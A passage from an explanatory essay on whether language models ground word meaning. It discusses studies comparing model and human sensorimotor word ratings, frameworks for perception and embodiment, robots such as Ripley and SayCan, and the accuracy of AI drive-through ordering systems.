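| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much people experience it through foot or leg actions | 0.38 | 0.58 |

In the earlier version, GPT-3.5's median correlation was 0.64 for the seven qualities that don't directly concern the senses or movement, and 0.35 for the eleven that do. GPT-4's medians were 0.77 and 0.57. The Google models also did significantly worse on the senses and movement than on the other qualities.

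People don't fully agree about these ratings, so a correlation below 1 isn't necessarily a failure. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared each model with individual people, and individual people with each other. On all seven non-sensory qualities, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts, they found no evidence that GPT-4 agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. For GPT-3.5, the same was true of four non-sensory qualities but none of the senses or body parts.

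GPT-4 matched people on four senses, including taste and interoception. For taste, the gap between its average agreement with people and people's agreement with each other was 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 2.79 for GPT-3.5, 5.46 for PaLM and 5.03 for Gemini. Without ever having tasted anything, GPT-4 could judge how much people experience different things through taste about as well as another person could.

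The researchers also compared words on several ratings at once, because "pasta" and "roses" may both score high for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles than to roses when taste and appearance also count. They treated each word's six sensory ratings as a point in six-dimensional space, measured the distances between the points, and checked whether people and models placed the same words close together. They did the same for the non-sensory ratings and for movement. The OpenAI models matched people slightly less well on the senses than on the non-sensory ratings, and much less well on movement. The Google models did much worse on both the senses and movement, with no significant difference between those two areas.

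### Did the pictures help?

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on qualities closely related to sight. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly people's ratings on each quality correlated with their ratings for sight. The strength of that correlation accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across the 18 qualities, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

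This fits the idea that training on images improves what a model learns about visible things, and perhaps about how they feel to the touch. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed most of them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of the images.

Two of their own results suggest caution. GPT-4 was far closer than GPT-3.5 to people's ratings for taste, but pictures probably don't explain the improvement, because those ratings have almost no correlation with people's ratings for sight (0.01). The researchers also found that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as further evidence that models struggle with finer sensory and motor features, but DeepSeek's published description of the model's training mentions only text. If that is accurate, a model can reach about GPT-4's level without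 pictures, and GPT-3.5's low scores were partly due to its own limits rather than to the lack of pictures.

### What agreement with the ratings shows

When the researchers asked ChatGPT how much it experienced things, it kept replying that it had no biological body, so they changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience". The reworded task tests knowledge about people. Someone born blind could do well at rating how much sighted people see various things, just as blind participants could explain why two bananas match in colour. A high score shows that a model has this knowledge, but not that it has experienced anything.

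The ratings are also crude. "Vinegar" and "honey" might get identical scores for taste. A model could give "hamburger" a high score using only the fact that people eat hamburgers, without any information about how they taste.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. PaLM failed to return ratings for some lists and supplied sensory ratings for only 2,474 words, so some of its low scores may reflect difficulty with the task. The human raters saw a picture of the five body parts, while the models were given a written description. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), which compares models with the same two collections, leaves out the body-part ratings for this reason. The question itself is also odd, since most people would hesitate if asked how much they experience a flower through actions of the torso.

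GPT-4 may agree more closely with people when the question is more natural. As a check, Xu and colleagues compared its ratings with another set of human ratings, which covered grasping. The correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for the Lancaster ratings of hand and arm actions. The two sets aren't equivalent, but the higher correlation weakens the claim that GPT-4 had learned little about what people do with their hands.

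Words on their own are also harder to rate than words in use. A "bun" might be bread or hair, and people experience these very differently. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* therefore collects ratings for ambiguous words in context. It also describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which models improved substantially after additional training on part of the Lancaster Norms. This training material consisted only of words and numbers, but the numbers were ratings that people had based on their bodily experience.

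*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), a commentary on the study, raises a more general problem. If language already contains a lot of sensory information, learning from language is hard to distinguish from learning from the senses. The commentary suggests comparing models trained on sounds or smells with text-only models, to see where the added sense makes a difference. Even if a text-only model did as well as the others, its success would depend on text written by people who could hear and smell.

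### Back to the burger bar

People write about buying and eating hamburgers all the time, so text seems to supply most of what the customer could say about them. A model can learn from it what goes into a hamburger, roughly what one costs, how to ask for one without onions, and that the customer may complain if the onions are there anyway. It can also learn that people taste and smell hamburgers, generally like them, and find them more appealing when hungry.

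Text is less good at conveying what she knows with her hands and mouth, such as how hard she can squeeze before the sauce runs out. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for why models did worst on movement. People may seldom describe their movements, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first is right, more detailed writing could fill much of the gap. For example, a manual for designers of artificial hands could include how much pressure a bun withstands, how far it flattens and when the patty starts to slide. If the second is right, a reader without hands could learn many correct sentences from the manual but would still have no idea how to hold a hamburger.

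The two explanations may both be right about different things. Someone who has read the manual could tell a friend that she is squeezing her hamburger too hard, and might still drop the first one he picked up. He would know what "squeeze" and "bun" mean but lack the skill of holding a hamburger. Likewise, a model's lack of that skill is weak evidence that it doesn't know the words. A text-only system's inability to pick out the hamburger on a tray, however, is closer to a gap in knowing the word "hamburger".

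Better scores would not settle the remaining disagreements. Suppose a text-only model ranked all 4,442 words exactly as people do on every quality. Harnad would say that it had an excellent description but still no direct grounding. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument would be no stronger, because it depends on where the word came from. Cappelen and Dever would say that the model had understood the question each time. The result would be hardest for Bender and Koller to explain, because they expected a system trained only on form to fail a sensitive enough test. They could fairly reply that a list of ratings isn't such a test, and ask the model to help someone fend off a real bear with sticks.

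## Do images, robot bodies or real order-taking supply what text leaves out?

A text-only system can't pick out the hamburger on a tray, but many current chatbots can do it easily from a photograph. Other systems move robot arms, use websites or take orders at drive-throughs. Each of these abilities adds something that text lacks, although not always what meaning requires according to the bodily, motivational or social claim.

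### Five levels of experience

In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) proposed a scale for comparing such additions. They sorted research on language learning into five levels, according to how much of the world the learner is exposed to. They also gave tests for the upper three levels. A learner that fails a level's test hasn't reached that level, but passing doesn't prove that it has.

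| Level | What the learner has | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | A limited, carefully prepared collection of text | None |
| Internet | Text on almost any subject | None |
| Perception | Sight, sound or touch as well | It would fail at its task without perceiving |
| Embodiment | The ability to act and perceive the results | Nobody could list all its possible actions and their results |
| Social | Dealings with people | It can't reach its goals without a person's cooperation |

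They illustrate the levels with the question of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner with a small corpus may know only that all three words are nouns for things people can hold. A learner with the internet's text may know that oranges and baseballs both roll. Pictures and video could show that an orange gives when squeezed, but the learner would probably misjudge how much force that takes, because people treat baseballs more roughly. A learner that had handled all three would know that an orange feels like a baseball in the hand but peels and squashes like a banana.

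Bisk and colleagues expected that a system with sight but no body probably couldn't say whether a paper plate or a ceramic one makes a better frisbee, because it had never thrown anything. They also thought training on text was reaching diminishing returns. Neither expectation has held up well. A chatbot's correct answer to the plate question proves little, because the question has been in print since 2020, but GPT-4o, which also had no body, did nearly as well as people on new questions of the same sort.

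The scale is still convenient for placing systems. *Embodied Language Learning* (Amin and Rayz, 2024) puts text-only models at the internet level and models trained on images and text at the perception level. Many chatbots of 2025 and 2026 are therefore at the perception level, at least when a task depends on a picture. Robots that act in real rooms have partly reached the embodiment level. The social level is harder to judge. Bisk and colleagues thought it required a lasting agent that has its own experiences and that people treat as having some social standing. They wrote that a chatbot lacked this standing but that researchers could still use one to investigate social life.

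### What pictures add

In one common method of learning from pictures, one network turns photographs into lists of numbers and another does the same for captions. Training moves the two lists closer together if the photograph and caption belong together, and further apart if they don't. After many millions of examples, a new photograph of a hamburger produces a list close to the one for "a hamburger", so the system can apply the word to something in front of a camera.

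Pictures also help because, as Bisk and colleagues point out, writers leave out what they assume everyone can see. Few people have written that customers face the till while they order, but a video of customers ordering shows it.

Training on images supplies part of the bodily grounding that text lacks, and it probably helped GPT-4 to rate words for visible things. It does little to ground meaning in goals or social practice. A camera gives a system nothing to gain or lose, and Brandom's parrot could recognise red without understanding the word.

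Some properties don't show in a picture either. Amin and Rayz mention weight, hardness and whether an opaque container is empty, which a person can find out by lifting it. A closed hamburger box, for example, looks the same with or without a hamburger in it.

Incao and colleagues make the stronger claim that no meaning can come from associating words with images. They imagine someone who doesn't know Aramaic seeing an Aramaic word and then the object it names. If she has never come across such an object, they argue, it will be just another symbol to her. That seems too strong, because someone who sees an unfamiliar fruit with its name beside it can go to the market and buy another one. She knows which fruit the word names, even if she doesn't know how it tastes or whether she should peel it.

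### Beliefs that a robot can check

Deb Roy, who built talking robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an early detailed account of what a body adds. In *Semiotic Schemas*, Roy (2005) gives the example of a man who tells his waiter, "This coffee is cold!" The remark is about a particular cup of coffee and may also be a way of getting a hot one. Roy calls these referential and functional meaning. He wanted a theory that covered both, but he worked mainly on referential meaning and left social meaning for later.

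Roy sets two conditions for a robot to have a grounded belief that a cup is on the table. The cup must have caused the belief, for example by reflecting light into the robot's camera. The belief must also let the robot predict the results of its actions, for example that its gripper would meet resistance if it closed at a certain spot. The robot can then test this prediction by closing its gripper there.

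Roy thought Harnad's 1990 proposal and some of his own earlier systems met only the first condition. If seeing a cup only puts a picture of it inside the robot, something still has to interpret the picture, and a second picture would need interpreting too. A prediction avoids this regress because the robot can compare it with what its sensors register next.

In Roy's theory, these beliefs belong to schemas, which are networks linking sensor readings, categories and actions. Suppose a camera finds an object and measures its width w and height h in pixels. The robot can use w × h, a rough area, for the word "large" and the ratio w/h for "long". A hot dog 180 pixels wide and 60 high has a ratio of 3, while a hamburger 120 wide and 80 high has a ratio of 1.5. To turn these numbers into categories, Roy's robots compared them with typical cases. If a typical long thing has a ratio of 3 and a typical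 short one has a ratio of 1, and both categories vary equally, the boundary is at 2, so the robot will call the hot dog long but not the hamburger.

Actions go into the same network. Each attempt to move an arm succeeds or fails, and the robot can take further readings during the movement. Roy's robot Ripley was an arm with seven joints, two small cameras on its gripper and sensors for touch and force. After looking away from a table, it could still match the objects on it to the ones it had seen before.

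If Ripley believes there is a cup in the next room because someone said so, that belief isn't directly grounded. Roy accepts such beliefs, provided that the robot has grounded some others without anyone's help. This is close to the moderate bodily claim that fitted the man who had never eaten a hamburger. By Roy's standard, a text-only system has no directly grounded beliefs. Searle would answer that a man doing the robot's calculations still wouldn't understand anything. Roy's theory doesn't rule that out, but it does explain how a robot could discover a mistake about a cup without a person pointing it out.

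Roy and his colleagues designed much of the schemas' structure by hand, which might look like the mistake that Nunes and Antunes saw in Shakey. Roy replies that his conditions concern how a particular belief arises and how the robot checks it, not who designed the network. That is reasonable, since people didn't design their own eyes either. But hand design limited his robots to small, simple parts of language.

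### Robots in kitchens

More recent robots get most of their vocabulary from language models. In 2022, Google researchers described SayCan, a system for a robot that fetched things in an office kitchen. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as picking up a sponge. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step in a request, and a second network estimated the robot's chance of succeeding at it in its current surroundings. The system multiplied the two numbers and chose the skill with the highest result.

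Suppose a woman says she has spilled her drink. The language model might give "pick up the mop" 0.6 and "pick up the sponge" 0.3. If there is no mop in the kitchen, the robot's chance of picking one up is 0, so the mop scores 0. If its chance of picking up the sponge is 0.8, the sponge scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the robot goes to get it. The system uses what people have written to work out what sponges are for, and the robot's training and sensors to estimate whether it can get one now.

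Later systems combined words and movements in a single network, with mixed results. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) learned from robot data and from pictures and text from the web, but Amin and Rayz report that this training didn't give the robot any new motions. They also describe PaLM-E, a language model that lost some of its general language ability when Google trained it further on robot tasks. Smaller versions lost more. In two other systems, the developers kept the language model's weights fixed during robot training, so nothing the robot did could change how the model used words. These two systems fit Incao and colleagues' criticism of language models that move robots' bodies like puppets.

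In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed a two-armed mobile robot tidying kitchens in homes that were not in its training data. People could ask it in ordinary language to put the dishes in the sink. This is a considerable advance on Ripley, and there are now far too many possible actions and results for anyone to list. But the robot, like RT-2, learned from web data as well as robot data.

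Robots like these are good evidence that a system can connect "plate" to plates it sees and grips. They don't show that a body improves a language model's understanding of words in general, and PaLM-E's losses suggest that learning to control a robot can even reduce the network capacity available for language. Amin and Rayz propose testing this directly by comparing a model trained through a robot with its original version on figurative language and physical reasoning. If handling objects improved the model's answers about objects it had never handled, the claim that bodily experience helps ground word meaning would gain support from machines as well as people.

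The robot gives less support to the motivational claim. It works towards a tidy kitchen, but it has no use for clean plates and lacks the internal needs that Kadambi and colleagues want engineers to build.

### Learning from results

A program can also act without a robot body. When the lunch-ordering program types "no onions" on a restaurant's website, the page changes to show the new order. Developers can have a program attempt thousands of such tasks and reward it for the ones it completes. If it types "no onions" in the delivery address box, the order comes out wrong and training makes that action less likely, so the words become connected to what happens when the program uses them.

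Bisk and colleagues thought that learning of this kind was essential. Their example is a toddler who tries saying "You're so lame!" to people and learns from their reactions how much it hurts. They complained that chatbots often didn't learn from individual experiences. That is still largely true, because a deployed chatbot's weights normally stay the same after a conversation. It can keep notes about a customer and consult them next time, but if it offends her, training won't correct it unless the developer later trains it on that conversation.

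Training on results is relevant to both the motivational and the social claim, because it gives a program limited goals and corrects it when it fails to meet them. But the developer chooses what counts as success. For a lunch-ordering program, success will often mean a confirmation page that lists no onions. In that case, the program won't be corrected if the hamburger arrives with onions anyway.

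### Which mug?

Robots that work with people also have to understand social norms. Suppose there are one clean mug and two dirty ones on a table, and someone tells a robot waiter, "Hand me the mug." The robot can see and grip all three, but to choose the right one, it has to know that waiters don't serve coffee in dirty mugs.

Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz, in *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution*, first checked how people handle such cases. They showed 54 people pictures of five scenes and asked them to click on the mug that somebody was about to take.

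| Scene | Most common choice | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Bob reaches for a mug in a café | His own | 98.1% |
| A waiter serves coffee | The empty one | 96.2% |
| Adam is about to knock his mug off the table | Adam's, although Bob is reaching | 88.8% |
| Adam is cleaning up | A dirty one | 81.4% |
| Adam is cooking | A clean one | 88.8% |

The researchers then gave GPT-3 short written descriptions of three similar situations. When dinner was being served, it correctly chose the clean mug. When they changed the story from serving to cleaning, it still chose the clean mug and wrote that the norm was to bring it. In the third story, one mug of hot coffee stood near the edge of the table, and GPT-3 chose the other one.

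GPT-3 dates from 2020, and three stories are a very small test. Abrams and colleagues expected that better models might get such cases right. Models have since improved a great deal on comparable questions about objects, such as the one about the swimming cap. GPT-3's mistakes are therefore weak evidence that a current model would bring a clean mug to someone washing up.

The researchers wrote the norms for their own robot as rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. The robot first lists every object that "the mug" could refer to, then removes any whose use would break a rule. One rule forbids using a dirty object if the action, object, place and activity all appear on certain lists, so it applies to bringing a mug in a dining room during serving. Another forbids touching things that belong to someone else, unless there is danger. With these rules, a one-armed, wheeled Fetch robot grabbed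 the dirty mug while cleaning up and the clean one while cooking.

A person can read the method's rules and see why the robot chose a mug. But somebody has to think of each exception in advance, which is also a weakness of the Yale restaurant script. The researchers also told the robot which activity was going on, whereas a human waiter can work that out by looking around. They acknowledge this limitation and leave it for later work.

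Like the norms of queuing, the robot's norms aren't part of what a word means, since a dirty mug is still a mug. But the experiment supports the view that people need social knowledge to work out which object a speaker is referring to.

Incao and colleagues think robots need more than a set of norms. Their roadmap calls for a body that plays an active role in how the robot learns, experience that builds up over time, and social skills. They write that a robot asked for a utensil from the pantry should consider whether someone else is using the pantry, whether the person asking is old enough to handle the utensil safely, and whether the request is urgent or accompanied by pointing.

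Incao and colleagues support the roadmap mainly with evidence about people. Children aged five to seven, for example, can judge how heavy a box is by watching somebody lift it. The bodily and social claims overlap here, because the child learns about weight from someone else's body. But this evidence is about how people learn, and Incao and colleagues don't report a robot that followed the roadmap and understood language better as a result, so the roadmap is still a proposal to be tested.

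### Orders at the drive-through

Companies have used machines to take orders, as the cashier does in the hamburger example. McDonald's began testing an order-taking system from IBM in 2021 and used it in more than 100 restaurants. It removed the system in 2024, after customers posted videos of wrong orders. According to Tasting Table's *5 Fast Food Chains Using AI Right Now*, one kind of mistake was adding hundreds of McNuggets to an order.

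McDonald's has since returned with ArchIQ, which uses Google's technology and includes a voice assistant called Archy. In June 2026 the company was testing it at five restaurants in the United States, according to ABC News's *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026). A franchise owner wrote on X that it had completed 90% of orders without help from staff. In September, McDonald's told investors that Archy was more than 90% accurate, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru*. The company plans to start the wider American rollout in 2027. Neither figure has been independently checked, and they measure different things, since a system can complete an order without help and still get it wrong.

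By July 2026, Taco Bell had voice ordering in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states, as Revell (2026) reported in *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*. The year before, its system had become a joke online when it glitched after a customer tried to order 18,000 cups of water, according to Entrepreneur's *Taco Bell Is Replacing Drive-Thru Workers With AI*. At Checkers and Rally's, a hamburger chain, voice AI took more than 11 million orders in 2026. Drivers there can switch from English to Spanish mid-order, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half*.

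The best outside evidence comes from mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers. Intouch Insight, a company that employs them, reported in 2025 that staff had to step in on 22% of orders taken by AI. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* gives mystery-shopping figures of 3% for Bojangles, 30% for Taco Bell and 33% for Wendy's. These average 22%, so they are probably the same result broken down by chain. For its annual study, Intouch Insight (2025) sent shoppers on 40 visits to each of three chains. If the figures come from those visits, Bojangles' 3% is a single order, and Taco Bell and Wendy's differ by only one order.

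PYMNTS reports that in 2026 the systems at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's completed 40% of orders without staff, double the rate of the year before. But if staff stepped in on 22% of orders in 2025, the systems completed 78% alone that year, and 40% would be a steep fall. Possibly 40% is the share of orders that needed help, which would be nearly double the 2025 rate. Part of that rise could come from a change in the chains covered, since Burger King apparently replaced Bojangles, which had needed the least help. Either way, the figures don't support the idea that these systems had become nearly independent.

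Customers got the right food somewhat less often when AI took the order. Loman AI's *Artificial Intelligence Drive-Thru* (2026) gives accuracy as 83% for AI, 87% for ordinary drive-through orders, and 95% when staff helped the AI. Loman sells a rival product that answers restaurants' telephones, so it has a reason to emphasize these problems, but MediaPost also reports that AI made ordering faster and less accurate in Intouch's 2025 study. Human crews still got about one ordinary order in eight wrong, even though they had bodies, experienced hunger and could lose their jobs.

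### Noise or missing grounding?

Tasting Table blames the failures at McDonald's on background noise and the nuances of language, which are different problems. A typical system turns sound into words, matches the words to menu items, and then sends the order to the kitchen. If a truck drives past and the system registers "ten" as "two hundred", the mistake has nothing to do with grounding, because a cashier could mishear the same word.

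But she would then ask, "Did you say two hundred?" Accepting the number looks more like a failure of what Searle called the Background, like sliding a mile-wide hamburger through the wall. Giving the system a correct transcript of the conversation could reveal the cause. If the mistake disappears, the problem was noise. If the system still orders hundreds of McNuggets, it lacks some knowledge about what people order for lunch. It may not need a body to get that knowledge, because a good text-trained model can probably tell that nobody in a family car wants 200 portions. The developers may not have had a model check the order.

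Restaurants can also set a limit on cups of water, but this has the same problem as Searle's extra clauses, since someone organising a marathon might want 18,000. In practice, restaurants don't try to write a rule for every case. The system hands unusual orders to staff, who still supply part of the Background because they know what to do without a rule.

The rate of staff intervention is therefore a measure of how much the system can't handle alone, but only a rough one, because staff also step in when the microphone breaks or a customer refuses to talk to a machine.

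### What success would show

If Archy eventually took every order correctly, that would show that a system can do this job without eating, being hungry or owing anybody money. Archy would never have been hungry, whereas Omar just wasn't hungry when he ordered.

It would show less about the bodily claim. An order-taker can connect "hamburger" to a menu item, a price and a message to the kitchen, and the cooks make the food. In this job the word works much like "rook", since the restaurant has fixed in advance nearly everything the system can do with it. A system that detected onions in the bag would have to connect the word to the food. According to PYMNTS, ArchIQ is supposed to check bags before they leave the window, so McDonald's may be moving toward such a system.

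The drive-through also raises a problem for the five levels. An order-taking system passes the test for the social level, because it can't complete an order without a customer's cooperation. But it fails the test for embodiment, which is supposed to come before the social level, because somebody could list nearly everything it can do. Bisk and colleagues could reply that the system doesn't really reach the social level because it has no standing. If it charges the woman for two hamburgers, she will complain to the restaurant, not to the system.

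An ordering system can, however, have something like a shared history with a driver. The franchise owner said that ArchIQ can respond when a regular customer asks, "Can I get my usual?" The system can't learn what one driver usually eats from general text, so it needs a record of her earlier visits. That record is a small part of the experience over time that Incao and colleagues ask for. A database can supply it, but a human cashier would also have to rely on memory.

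Friendliness has turned out to be fairly easy to supply. In Intouch Insight's 2025 results, AI scored 83% for friendliness and employees scored 79%. Intouch Insight explains that one chain deliberately chose a digital-sounding voice so that customers would know they were talking to a machine. That system scored 19 percentage points lower for tone than the friendliest one, but more of the chain's shoppers called ordering easy and smooth than at the other chains. Customers evidently didn't need the system to sound like a person to get their food.

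Chick-fil-A has nevertheless decided to keep people at the drive-through. Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, regards human contact as central to the chain's hospitality, according to *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering as fast-food rivals embrace technology* (Betz, 2026). He may be right about what customers value. A greeting can matter to someone because another person took the trouble to give it, and a recording of the same words wouldn't replace that. But this reason for wanting a human cashier would hold even if the machine understood every word of the order.
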